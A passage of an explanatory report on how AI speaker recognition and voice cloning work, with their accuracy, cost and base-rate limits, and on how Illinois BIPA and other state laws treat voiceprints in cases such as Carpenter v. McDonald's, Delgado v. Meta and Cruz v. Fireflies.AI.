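# Legal limits on identifying, tracking and cloning people by voice with AI

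## How machines recognize and copy voices

Speaker recognition software works out who is speaking, while speech recognition software turns what they say into text. Voice cloning uses a sample of a person's speech to produce new speech that sounds like them. A few seconds of audio can be enough for speaker recognition or voice cloning, which share much of the same technology.

Legislators wrote the early laws on voice data with enrollment in mind. A bank customer would knowingly record a phrase, and the bank's software would store a template of the voice and compare later callers with it. Today the same comparison works on voicemails, podcasts, recorded meetings and customer service calls, whose speakers never enrolled. Whether the rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom still work for such recordings depends on how the rules are worded, what the software computes,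 how often it is wrong and what it costs to run.

### From a recording to a match

*Speaker Retrieval in the Wild* (Loweimi, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for old BBC footage that illustrates how machines recognize a voice. The researchers worked with 409 hours of footage from Northern Ireland, in 12,594 videos dating from 1948 to 1979. They extracted the sound, evened out the volume and converted everything to 16,000 samples per second. A diarization program then split each soundtrack by speaker, without naming anyone. Next, a neural network turned each stretch of speech into a voice embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length, and the researchers averaged the lists for each speaker. To find a person, they computed an embedding from a query clip in the same way, compared it with every stored speaker and ranked the videos by their best score. The people in the footage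 had no part in this process, since they were recorded decades before the software existed.

To build the network, engineers train it to tell thousands of people apart from recordings of their voices. They then remove the final layer, which sorts speech among the training speakers, and use the numbers from an earlier layer as an embedding. Embeddings of one person's recordings lie closer together than embeddings of different people's recordings. This also holds for people who weren't in the training data, so the network doesn't have to be retrained to search for someone new. An embedding typically has a few hundred numbers, and no single number has a meaning of its own, as Wang, Zhu and Li note in *M-Vec* (2024).

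Software usually compares two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by the angle between them, a measure called cosine similarity:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold, and any pair that reaches it counts as a match. The score is not a probability, so 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the speakers are the same. Each network also needs its own threshold. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) reports thresholds of 0.4752 for one network and 0.6131 for another, both set to accept 2% of impostors.

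The threshold determines two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The miss rate is the share of comparisons between two recordings of the same person that it wrongly rejects. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of face matching, which shares this vocabulary, calls the miss rate the "false non-match rate". A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches and more misses. Researchers often quote the equal error rate, the value at which the two rates are equal, because it summarizes accuracy in one number, but few operators would choose to run a system at the threshold that produces it.

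Embeddings serve several tasks that the law may treat differently. Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed person, a one-to-one comparison. Speaker identification searches a database for the speaker, a one-to-many comparison. In the open-set version, which *VoxBlink2* (2024) measures, the speaker may not be in the database, so the correct result is sometimes no match. Diarization only separates the voices within a recording. pyannoteAI, a company that sells diarization and identification, warns that "SPEAKER_00" in one file is not the same person as "SPEAKER_00" in another. Plain transcription needs no speaker embedding.

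Diarization and identification can use the same kind of data. In *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues separated speakers by a common method, computing an embedding for every three-second window of sound and grouping the similar ones. A meeting app that prints only "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" may therefore have computed, at least briefly, the same kind of data that an identification system stores. Lawyers dispute whether such data already count as a voiceprint under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA).

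### How accurate the matching is

Speaker recognition is close to perfect on VoxCeleb, the test that researchers quote most, which consists of celebrity speech from online video. *ReDimNet2* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 0.29% on VoxCeleb's standard list of comparisons, and *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites another system that reached 0.14%.

A model's VoxCeleb score is a poor guide to its accuracy in a call center or a street interview. Shangguan, Xu and Wang tested 18 public models on 9.15 million comparisons covering 11 kinds of condition, and the best model had an average equal error rate of 9.96%. Even the leading models had rates of 20% to 22% on the accent and dialect tests, and of 26% to 27% when the genre of the recording changed. The test sets mix several difficulties at once, so these results do not isolate the effect of an accent or a genre.

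The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run speaker recognition evaluations since 1996. *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 round as the latest. That round is a harder and more realistic test than VoxCeleb. According to NIST's evaluation plan (2024), it used telephone calls and sound from videos in Tunisian Arabic, French and English, with 5 to 60 seconds of speech in each test recording. NIST never compared a man's voice with a woman's, which removed the easiest comparisons. Eleven teams took part, and *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains when teams could train on any data they liked. The joint team from Johns Hopkins and MIT reached an equal error rate of 3.60% with its own choice of training data, against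 5.96% with the data NIST prescribed.

In *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025) took a publicly available network with an equal error rate of 0.76% on VoxCeleb and tuned it on telephone speech. Its equal error rate on the NIST material was still 8.06%.

Speaker recognition loses the most accuracy on short recordings. Across the 18 models in Shangguan and colleagues' comparison, the average equal error rate on VoxCeleb speech was 4.7% with three seconds of audio and 31.2% with half a second, where guessing would give 50%. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) describes a method that cuts the error on one-second clips by more than half, to 8.3%. *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* (2026) tested several networks on very short utterances from real traffic, and the best had an equal error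 rate of 30.57%.

Telephone sound also makes recognition less accurate, though how much depends on the product. *Beyond EER* (2026) compares four systems on the same speech at 16,000 samples per second and at 8,000, the usual telephone rate. At the lower rate, the equal error rate rose from 4.75% to 29.70% for TitaNet, an open model, and from 2.60% to 6.06% for a system from the research institute SRI. Results vary by a comparable amount with noise and echo. In OpenSVBench, two networks of the same basic design, trained on different data, scored 6.5% and 23.5%. Cleaning up the audio first can increase errors. In the live-traffic study, one popular noise remover made every leading network worse, by 2 to 5 percentage points.

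Voices also change over time, so an old recording identifies a person less reliably than a new one, though it still works most of the time. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* reports that, at a fixed threshold, a strong network rejected 5.19% of genuine speakers within a day of enrollment and 12.96% after a year or more.

Evidence on differences between groups of speakers is patchier. The Johns Hopkins and MIT team's revised system had similar equal error rates for men (3.31%) and women (3.44%). But calculating an equal error rate for each group assumes a separate threshold for each, and real systems normally apply one threshold to everybody. *Fair-Gate* (2026) explains that training can shift the scores of men and women by different amounts, so that one shared threshold produces unequal errors. *VIPBench* (2026), which compares software with human listeners, offers tentative evidence of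 differences by accent and ethnicity. Ten of its eleven models matched human judgments least closely for the same one of five sociophonetic groups (speakers sorted by social background and way of speaking). With only 20 speakers in each group, the researchers did not test whether the difference was more than chance.

### What a search costs

Voice matching has become so cheap that its price hardly restrains anyone. pyannoteAI's *Transparent pricing that adapts to your scale* lists €0.015 for creating a voiceprint, and the company bills identification at its diarization rate, €0.112 per hour of audio on the entry plan. Searching the whole 409-hour BBC archive for one person would cost about €46 at these rates. Creating the voiceprint requires no more than 30 seconds of clean speech. Engineers still call this step "enrollment", but the customer can use any clip of anyone, without that person's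 participation or knowledge.

Google Cloud's *Speaker ID pricing* lists a charge of $0.01 per verification, with free enrollment. At that price, comparing one voice with a million people one pair at a time would cost $10,000. Searching a database of stored embeddings avoids the need for separate verifications. Wang and colleagues stored 10 million embeddings in about 9.8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and found the ten nearest to a query in 0.76 seconds on an ordinary server processor. Shrinking each embedding from 256 numbers to 16 cut the search to 0.08 seconds but raised the equal error rate from about 1.2% to 2.6%.

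A hobbyist can do the rest of the process with open models. The largest ReDimNet2 network has 12.3 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a large language model, and the smallest has 1.1 million. Microsoft has retired its speaker recognition service, according to its November 2025 release notes, but anyone who relied on it can run a free model instead. Large collections of recordings reliably labeled with speakers' names are still expensive, but banks, phone companies, meeting platforms and governments already have them.

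### A worked example: searching a million people

Searching a large database for a voice can be inexpensive but unreliable. Suppose that someone searches for an unknown speaker in a database of 1,000,000 people that includes the speaker, using software with a false match rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 1%. Both rates are optimistic unless the recordings are clean and fairly long. The speaker's entry has a 99% chance of matching, but the other 999,999 entries will produce about 1,000 false matches. The search therefore returns about 1,001 names, each with about a 0.1% chance of being right.

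For a database of *N* people, a false match rate *f*, a miss rate *m* and a probability *p* that the speaker is in the database at all, the expected share of correct matches is

$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+f(N-p)}$$

With the same software, the result depends almost entirely on the length of the list:

| People on the list | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are right, if the speaker is on the list | The same share, if there is only a 50% chance of that |
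|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90.9% | 83.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 49.8% | 33.1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9.0% | 4.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The formula counts every match equally, which somewhat understates the software's usefulness, because an investigator would start with the highest scores and the true speaker will often be near the top. But *ReDimNet2+* (2026) warns that a network with a low equal error rate can still rank badly in a large collection, for instance because of "hubness", where a few entries are near neighbors of very many queries. And when the speaker is not in the database, someone else will still rank first.

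A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more people who are on the list. Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero (2023) measured this in *VoxWatch* with watchlists of different sizes, counting a false alarm whenever a stranger's clip matched anyone on the list. With the miss rate held at 5%, false alarms for one older network rose from 2.4% to 16.1% as the list grew from 50 people to 500. (If the comparisons were independent, the rate would have risen to about 21.6%, so this simple calculation somewhat overestimates false alarms here.) With false alarms held at 0.5% instead, misses rose from 10.1% to 21.1%. Their strongest network did much better, with a false alarm rate of 3.7% for a list of 1,210 people, though that is still far fewer than a million.

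NIST applies the same reasoning in its scoring. It assumes that the target is the speaker in only 1% or 0.5% of comparisons, so a percentage point of false alarms counts 99 or 199 times as much against a team's score as a percentage point of misses.

Small lists of possible speakers are easy to get. A calendar invitation names the people in a meeting, and a phone number usually narrows a caller to one household. Accuracy also depends on who is on the list. *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) reports that a system correctly identified between 76.2% and 91.5% of enrolled speakers across different sets of 75 people. Even so, ordinary business records can turn a poor identification tool into a good one. A company that says its voice data cannot identify anyone may therefore be wrong about its own customers, even if the data could not pick out one person in a search of the whole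 country.

### From recognizing a voice to copying it

Voice cloning grew in part out of speaker recognition. Jia and Zhang (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, linked three separately trained networks. The first, a speaker encoder, was trained to verify speakers on noisy recordings of thousands of people and computed an embedding of a voice from only seconds of speech. The second, a synthesis network, used that embedding and a written text to produce a spectrogram, a map of a sound's energy at each frequency over time. The third turned the spectrogram into speech.

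During training, the synthesis network learned how words sound for many different embeddings, which are lists of numbers. A user can then copy a new person's voice by supplying a new embedding, with no further training. The network produced natural speech in the voices of people who were not in the training data. When Jia and Zhang fed in random embeddings, they got voices unlike any of the training speakers, which is good evidence that the embeddings encoded the voice.

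Some current cloning systems still work from an embedding. Many others take the reference clip itself as input and continue in the same voice, and developers who want a closer likeness adapt a model to a longer recording. Developers often then use speaker recognition as quality control on the output. *ConversationalVoice* (2026) used a verification network to compare its generated speech with the intended speaker's reference recording, and the average similarity was between 0.983 and 0.991 at every stage.

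Because of this shared machinery, a company that clones voices may compute and keep the data that laws on voice identification regulate, even if it never tries to identify anybody. It also means that a high similarity score shows only that a recording sounds like a person, not that the person spoke. These scores follow human hearing to some extent. In *VIPBench*, the average listener agreed with the majority of other listeners on 73% of voice pairs, and the best model agreed with the majority on 79%. Software could therefore be useful in a dispute over whether a clone resembles someone, though the standard there is what people hear.

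### The kinds of law involved

Five bodies of law apply to different parts of this process. Biometric statutes, of which BIPA is the best known, regulate the collection and storage of data that can identify a person by physical traits, including the voice. Data protection law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation in the EU and its British counterpart, covers any information about an identifiable person, including ordinary recordings and embeddings. It sets stricter conditions for biometric data used to identify someone. Wiretap laws govern the recording or interception of a conversation, before any software has analyzed it. Constitutional limits, such as the US Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, apply to the state and mostly not to private companies. Publicity rights let people control the commercial use of their identity, which in many US states includes their voice.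 Together with newer statutes on digital replicas, these rights are the main legal protection in the US against unwanted voice clones.

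## When a voice recording counts as a voiceprint

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a company to obtain a written release before it collects someone's voiceprint, but does not define the term. The act plainly covers a bank customer who deliberately enrolls in voice identification. Courts have had to decide whether it also covers someone who left a voicemail or spoke in a recorded meeting.

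### BIPA's two definitions

The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* defines two kinds of protected data. A "biometric identifier" is a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. "Biometric information" is any information based on a biometric identifier and "used to identify an individual", however a company captures, converts, stores or shares it. Because both definitions require a biometric identifier, a dispute over voice data usually starts with whether a voiceprint ever existed.

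The act also lists items that are not biometric identifiers, such as photographs, writing samples, signatures and descriptions of height or hair color. Voice recordings are not on the list. A plaintiff could argue that legislators therefore meant BIPA to cover recordings, but the argument is weak because a recording would still have to be a voiceprint.

To name the speaker in a recording, a system measures the voice, computes an embedding and looks for a match. BIPA does not specify which of these steps creates a voiceprint.

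### The McDonald's drive-through

In early 2020 Shannon Carpenter ordered food from an AI voice assistant at a McDonald's drive-through in Lombard, Illinois, and later sued the company under BIPA. Carpenter alleged that the assistant measured the pitch, volume and duration of customers' speech, worked out their age, gender, accent and nationality, and recognized repeat customers partly by using license plate scans. McDonald's replied that the software only interpreted orders.

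Judge Charles Norgle let the main claim go ahead in January 2022 in *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation* (reproduced by FindLaw). He held that pitch, volume, accent and similar features are not voiceprints individually, because none can single out one person. Combinations of features can, as embeddings show. Norgle thought it plausible that the assistant had collected such a combination, since understanding an order takes more analysis than recording it. Judges assume at this stage that the facts in the complaint are true, and he called the inference "far from proven".

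The ruling draws on a 2017 opinion of the Illinois Attorney General, who described a voiceprint as a record of mechanical measurement and distinguished it from a simple recording. But Norgle rejected the idea that McDonald's must have identified Carpenter. A company can violate BIPA, Norgle wrote, by collecting a voiceprint that "merely could be used to identify a plaintiff". The wording of the act supports this capability test, since only the definition of biometric information mentions use. The timing of consent also supports it, because a company needs the release before it collects the data, when it cannot yet have used them to identify anyone.

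McDonald's (2023) argued for the opposite reading in its motion for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. It said that the word "identifier" already implies identification, and that every other item on the list, such as a fingerprint, is a means of identifying people. It also cited *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defines a voiceprint as a pattern of "curved lines and whorls" that a machine makes to identify a speaker. That definition describes a printed picture of sound. Taken literally, it would exclude the lists of numbers that speaker recognition now uses, even the template a bank stores for an enrolled customer, so only the part about purpose is useful for judging current software.

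McDonald's had a stronger argument on the facts. According to its motion, the assistant turned speech into phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), matched them to menu items and kept no speech features afterwards. Carpenter's own expert agreed that the assistant did not perform speaker recognition. The remaining issue was the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, numbers that summarize the sound in each short slice of speech. McDonald's called them a mere mathematical representation of the signal.

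These coefficients are hard to classify because engineers use them for both speech recognition and speaker recognition. They retain information about the speaker even when a company wants only the words. A suit over Apple's Siri raises a similar problem on a much larger scale. Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026) describes the January 2026 decision in *Zaluda v. Apple*, in which Judge Michael Mullen allowed Illinois users, 2.6 to 3.9 million by Apple's estimate, to sue as a group. The plaintiffs say that Siri's speech recognition computes "feature vectors" from every utterance and that these could identify the speaker. Mullen decided only that one case could settle the question for all of the users. If the plaintiffs win, ordinary dictation could count as creating voiceprints, even for people who never turned on a feature that recognizes their voice.

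### Zellmer and the face signatures

The most influential ruling on capability, *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), concerns faces. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but friends uploaded photos of him. Facebook computed a "face signature", a string of numbers, for each face in a photo and compared it with stored templates of users' faces to suggest whom to tag. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld summary judgment for Meta, Facebook's parent company. The judges found no real dispute that the signatures could not identify a person, so BIPA did not cover them.

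The court gave weight to the fact that the signatures were abstract and nobody could reconstruct a face from them. Meta also had no template of Zellmer to compare them with. But the court found "particularly persuasive" a 2020 Illinois ruling, *Hazlitt v. Apple*, under which BIPA applies to a company that could identify people from face scans even if it does not. Meta won, but a plaintiff with better evidence could meet the same test.

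If courts applied the abstraction argument to voices, it would exclude too much from BIPA. A voice embedding, like a face signature, contains no readable name, but it identifies a person once it matches an embedding with a name attached. If abstraction alone were enough to escape the act, even the templates of customers who had deliberately enrolled would not be covered. The lack of a template to match against is a better reason for the result, though it oddly implies that the same string of numbers could be a biometric identifier at a company that has a matching template and not at one that doesn't.

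### Delgado v. Meta

Natalie Delgado, an Illinois user of Facebook and Messenger, sued Meta in August 2023, alleging that it had taken her voiceprint without consent. She had used the apps to dictate texts, send voice messages and make audio calls. She had no direct evidence of how Meta processed her voice. Her complaint cited a patent on identifying users by voiceprint, which Facebook had applied for in 2016, and a January 2023 privacy notice that mentioned "voice recordings which may be used to identify you".

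Meta answered that it had only recorded her voice, that owning a patent does not prove a company uses the invention, and that it had written its privacy notice to comply with California law, which regulates recordings. In February 2024, Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found the complaint sufficient in *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024). She adopted the capability test from the Illinois cases and noted that the privacy notice addressed everyone in the United States. She wrote that recordings that may be used to identify a person are more than "mere voice recordings", so she did not have to decide what separates a recording from a voiceprint.

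Illston also declined to dismiss the claim that Meta collected voiceprints through other people's devices. In one example in the patent, a woman called Jan watches television at Marsha's house. A device there recognizes Jan from her voiceprint and her connection to Marsha on the social network, then chooses advertisements for both. Comparing a voice against a short list of friends would make the matching more reliable. Illston left for later the question of whether Meta ever built such a system. Illston dismissed two other claims, about profiting from the data and storing them insecurely, but the claims about consent and a published deletion policy remained.

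The Ninth Circuit had already decided *Zellmer* when the two sides in *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc* argued over evidence. Delgado wanted to know what Meta could do with the recordings, but Meta wanted to answer questions only about technology it had "set up" to process the voices of Illinois users. Meta objected that BIPA is not concerned with whether a company could turn recordings into other data that could then identify someone. In a January 2025 discovery order, Illston told Meta to answer without limiting itself to technology it had set up. She left the legal point for summary judgment, so Meta had to disclose its capabilities first. Even a company that eventually wins may have to go through the same process. *Takeaways from recent Meta BIPA decision*, by the biometric privacy lawyer David Oberly, similarly concludes from the 2024 ruling that companies struggle to get these suits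 dismissed early.

Illston denied Meta summary judgment in May 2026, and the decision became public in June (MLex, *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings*, 2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg quotes her reasoning in *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*. Meta argued again that BIPA does not cover "mere voice recordings" and that it had never used Delgado's recordings to identify her. Illston replied that the question was whether Meta could identify her from them. Meta also argued that a voiceprint requires enrollment, in which a user knowingly submits a voice sample tied to a name. Illston held that other ways of linking a voice to a person are enough.

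Delgado offered evidence that Meta could link recordings to user accounts and had systems for probabilistic matching, which estimate the likelihood that two pieces of data belong to the same person. *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio* (Dinzeo, 2026) describes the factual dispute as whether Meta's voice processing and account data could together identify users by their voices. Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, an article mainly about suits over AI training, attributes the dispute to expert opinions and records of Meta's systems.

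Linking a recording to an account does not by itself show that the voice can identify anyone. When Delgado sent a voice message while logged in, Meta knew who she was from the login. But the login also gave Meta a recording with her name attached, which is what enrollment produces. If Meta had a matching system, it could use that recording to recognize her elsewhere, for example in the background of a friend's call. Evidence of the account link and evidence of a matching system therefore both matter, and a jury could still find that Meta was never able to recognize her by voice.

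Illston expressly declined to say "at what point voice data transforms" from a recording into a voiceprint. Meta asked for permission to appeal before trial. MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) summarizes the question as whether a recording counts as a voiceprint simply because the company could convert it into a different type of data that, combined with its other data, could identify the speaker. Illston refused permission in July. According to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026), she held that *Zellmer* had already supplied the legal standard. That is only partly convincing, because in *Zellmer* Meta had already computed the face signatures, and the judges asked what those signatures could do. They did not have to decide whether photos would count merely because Meta could compute signatures from them.

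### Whether every stored recording is a voiceprint

Read at its broadest, the capability test would cover almost any clear recording of a voice. A plumber with a voicemail inbox and a list of customers' phone numbers could use free software to start matching voices the same day. If "could" means whatever available technology allows, the plumber already has a collection of voiceprints and needs a signed release from every caller. That reading would make "voiceprint" mean the same thing as "recording". It would also contradict *Rivera v. Google*, a 2017 Illinois federal ruling that McDonald's cited, in which the judge said that a journalist who records someone without generating a voiceprint does not violate the act.

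The best reply is that the test is what the defendant can do with the data it holds. *Zellmer* supports that reading, because the judges examined how Meta's system worked, not what a determined stranger could do with the same photos. Illston's discovery order also concerned Meta's abilities. On this view, a company's existing software, its named recordings and the number of people it has to choose among all matter.

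Illinois federal judges have not settled on one test for a voiceprint, as the cases quoted in Illston's 2024 ruling show. *Robinson v. Lake Ventures* (2023) defines a voiceprint as data unique to an individual that could be used to identify someone, so a stranger's embedding may qualify wherever it is stored. *Daichendt v. CVS Pharmacy* (2022), a ruling that the judge later modified, requires that the collection made the defendant capable of determining the plaintiffs' identities, so an embedding qualifies only if the company can find out whose it is. *Rivera* is narrower than either, at least as worded, because it defines a biometric identifier as measurements "used to identify a person".

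Focusing on the defendant rules out the most extreme results but leaves many ordinary businesses unsure whether their recordings count as voiceprints. Matching software is now cheap, so companies differ mainly in whether they have recordings with names attached, and any company that records calls from account holders has those. A company's capability can also change while its recordings stay the same. If it buys a matching tool in 2027, it is unclear whether its calls from 2024 become voiceprints. If they do, it would be too late to obtain the release that BIPA requires before collection.

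A narrower rule would avoid this problem. A recording would produce a voiceprint only when someone computes measurements from it that software can match to a person. Companies would know when they need consent, and the rule fits the Attorney General's description of a voiceprint as a record of measurement. But an archive of named recordings would fall outside BIPA's rules on storage and deletion, even though a thief could turn it into a searchable database within hours. Illston's refusal to end the case makes the narrower rule harder to defend in her court, but she did not hold that recordings are voiceprints.

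Accuracy complicates all of these readings. Neither the 2024 ruling nor the 2025 order sets an error-rate threshold. Reliability depends heavily on how many people are on the list, so a court that asks whether a company "could" identify someone also needs to ask how many people the company would be choosing from.

### Four kinds of voice data

The table shows how three readings of BIPA would apply to data that companies commonly hold. The answers are inferences from the rulings, and only those for enrolled profiles are close to certain.

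| What the company holds | The company must have identified someone | The data must be able to identify someone | It is enough that the company's systems could produce such data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw audio | No voiceprint | No voiceprint | Possibly a voiceprint |
| A "Speaker 1" label | No voiceprint | The label is not, but the embeddings behind it may be | Possibly a voiceprint |
| A stored embedding without a name | No voiceprint | Probably a voiceprint, if there is something to match it with | Probably a voiceprint |
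| An enrolled profile | A voiceprint once the company uses it | A voiceprint | A voiceprint |

*Delgado* left open whether raw audio counts as a voiceprint. Even under the broadest reading in the table, it should not count for a company with neither named samples nor matching software. In another decision that McDonald's cited, a federal court in Delaware held in 2023 that voice audio alone is not a biometric identifier.

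It is harder to decide whether diarization creates a voiceprint. A label such as "Speaker 1" doesn't identify anyone, but any voice embeddings behind it could if the company compared them with named samples. A meeting platform may already have such samples, because it receives each participant's audio through that person's own account. Other apps receive one mixed recording and a list of invitees, and can't match voices to names without more information.

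A company that deletes voice embeddings after a few seconds may still need consent under BIPA. The law requires consent to "collect, capture" or "otherwise obtain" a biometric identifier, and it sets no minimum retention time for this requirement to apply. But McDonald's argued that a company that retains no speech features has not collected any. Meeting assistants have made the issue pressing. *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy*, by Epstein Becker Green, discusses one example, the suit against Fireflies.AI.

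Rulings on photo apps offer the closest comparison, but they conflict. In *Hazlitt*, which concerned the grouping of pictures by face in Apple's Photos app, the judge thought it was enough that the software could identify people. In *G.T. v. Samsung* (2024), another Illinois federal judge dismissed a similar claim, partly because the app only grouped unnamed faces and left users to add the names. By that reasoning, diarization alone would not create a voiceprint. The better view is probably that diarization creates one only when the company can also connect the grouped speech to particular people.

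A stored embedding without a name carries more risk, because it can be matched at any time. If a call center holds unnamed embeddings of past callers and named ones of current customers, comparing the two sets could identify many of the unnamed callers. Even without any names, the company could tell that the same person had called five times. It is unclear whether this counts as identifying someone. Carpenter alleged that McDonald's recognized repeat customers at different restaurants, which does not require a name, and Norgle treated the allegation as important. A rule that required a name would let companies track people by voice as long as they never learned who those people were.

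An enrolled profile links a voice embedding to a named person so that software can recognize them later. Legislators wrote BIPA with this case in mind, and the dispute here is about whether the consent was valid rather than whether the profile counts as a voiceprint.

### States that draw the line elsewhere

California's privacy act defines biometric information to include voice recordings from which a template such as a voiceprint "can be extracted", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Rise of Text to Speech AI Models Part 2* (2024). Current software can extract one from almost any clear recording, so this wording is broader than anything in BIPA's definitions. But since 2023 the opening of California's definition has referred to characteristics that a business uses, or intends to use, to establish someone's identity, so a voicemail that nobody plans to analyze may fall outside it. Consent can also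 end a case, regardless of how the law defines biometric information. In September 2026 a judge dismissed a California voiceprint suit against Meta after finding that the plaintiff had authorized the use of his voice data, as Kimery (2026) reports in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*.

Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act takes nearly the opposite approach. Its definition of biometric data includes a voiceprint used to identify a specific individual but excludes an audio recording "or data generated therefrom". An embedding computed from a stored call is generated from a recording, so read literally, the exclusion applies even when a company uses the embedding to identify the speaker. A court might resist that reading because it would leave few voiceprints for the definition to cover. Those would mostly be made from live speech, as when a customer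 knowingly enrolls at a microphone, so the law would not protect people whose voices were searched for in an archive.

Connecticut's 2022 privacy act avoids the worst of this problem by excluding recordings and data generated from them, unless a company generates the data to identify a specific individual. The act would cover searching old calls for a named person, but not transcription and probably not diarization. As in European law, the test is the company's purpose, so a company can meet it without proving what its systems cannot do.

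Vermont has its own exclusion. Bloomberg Government's *State Privacy Laws Poised to Fight Unauthorized Voice Cloning* calls the exclusion's application to cloned voices uncertain and describes a tension with BIPA, which protects a voiceprint that could identify a person even if nobody uses it to do so. A company that operates nationwide could therefore hold one unnamed embedding that is probably a voiceprint in Illinois but may not be biometric data in Virginia. In California and Connecticut, the embedding's status would depend on the company's intentions.

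## Whose consent is needed, and what counts as consent

A company that collects a voiceprint in Illinois needs a signed release from the person who spoke. A phone company that checks its customers' identity by voice can easily get this release, because it deals directly with each customer who enrolls. The maker of a meeting assistant usually deals with only one person in the meeting, but its software records everyone.

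### What BIPA requires

Section 15 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) first requires a company that possesses biometric data to publish a written policy with a retention schedule and guidelines for destroying the data. The company must destroy the data once it has fulfilled the original purpose for collecting it, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Each new interaction restarts the three years, so a phone company can keep a regular caller's voice template for decades if it still uses the template for that purpose. The deadline is harder to apply to someone whose voice a company picked up in another person's meeting, because it is unclear whether the person recorded ever interacted with the company.

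Under subsection (b), before a company collects or otherwise obtains a person's voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what specific purpose, and how long it will collect, store and use the data. It must also first receive a written release from the person or a legally authorized representative, which would normally mean someone like a child's parent. The host of a meeting has no authority to sign the release for guests.

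Since August 2, 2024, the definition of a written release has expressly included an electronic signature, which can be a "sound, symbol, or process" that someone adopts with the intent to sign, so clicking a button is enough. A spoken "yes" on a recorded call might also be enough, but the notice still has to be in writing, so a call center would need to send a text message or an email before the caller says yes. An employer can make signing a condition of employment, which European law would rarely accept as free consent.

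The remaining duties apply after collection. A company may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from biometric data, even with the person's consent. It may disclose the data only if the person agrees, if the disclosure completes a financial transaction the person requested, or if a law, warrant or subpoena requires it. A meeting app that sends voiceprints to an outside supplier would therefore normally need each speaker's agreement to that disclosure too. The company must also protect the data with the reasonable care usual in its industry, and at least as well as it protects other sensitive information, such as account numbers.

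The legislators' findings at the start of the act refer to finger scans at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. The act's sequence of notice, signature and collection suits those places, because a clerk can hand a customer a form before scanning a finger.

### How specific the notice must be

Even deliberate enrollment can fall short of consent. Voice ID, a feature of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, recognizes enrolled users. Maatman and Zmick describe the sign-up process in *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed*. A screen explained that the feature "enables Alexa to learn your voice" and recognize the user on any Alexa device. It linked to terms of use that mentioned an "acoustic model" of the user's voice characteristics. The user then tapped "Agree and Continue".

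Three enrolled users sued anyway, and in November 2023 a federal court in Illinois let their claim go ahead in *Wilcosky v. Amazon*. Amazon argued that any reasonable customer would have known what it was collecting. The court called it "a close call", but found it plausible that the notice was inadequate because Amazon had never specifically told users that it was collecting a voiceprint, a biometric identifier. The court added in a footnote that a company need not copy the wording of the act. Maatman and Zmick, whose firm advises companies, object that the court did not explain how any other wording would be adequate.

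In November 2025, the judge in *Gunderson v. Amazon.com, Inc* (Valderrama, 2025) allowed people who had enrolled in Voice ID to sue as a group. If they win, a company could show a customer a screen about recognizing voices, have them press a button to agree, and still violate Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) by collecting their voiceprint. To be safe, a company that argues in court that it doesn't collect biometric data would still have to tell its customers that it does.

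A less demanding notice requirement would have spared Amazon some trouble, but "learn your voice" is vague because it could also describe software that adjusts to an accent to transcribe it better. Someone who reads "voiceprint" is more likely to understand that the company could recognize their voice later.

### Meetings where one person turns on the recorder

On November 18, 2025, Katelin Cruz, who was in Illinois, joined a virtual meeting hosted by a local organization, Western Illinois Dreamers. Another participant used the organization's account to turn on Fireflies, an AI assistant that joins and transcribes calls on Zoom, Microsoft Teams or Google Meet. A month later, Cruz sued the company that makes Fireflies.

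In her complaint, *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* (Werman and Frawley, 2025), Cruz alleges that Fireflies analyzed her voice to tell her apart from the other speakers, attributed statements to her in the transcript and kept her voiceprint. She had no Fireflies account and had signed nothing. She accepts that the software can announce its presence in a meeting, but alleges that it does not tell participants about voiceprints or ask for their written consent. She also alleges that the company has published no retention schedule, only a promise to delete personal information it decides is "no longer needed".

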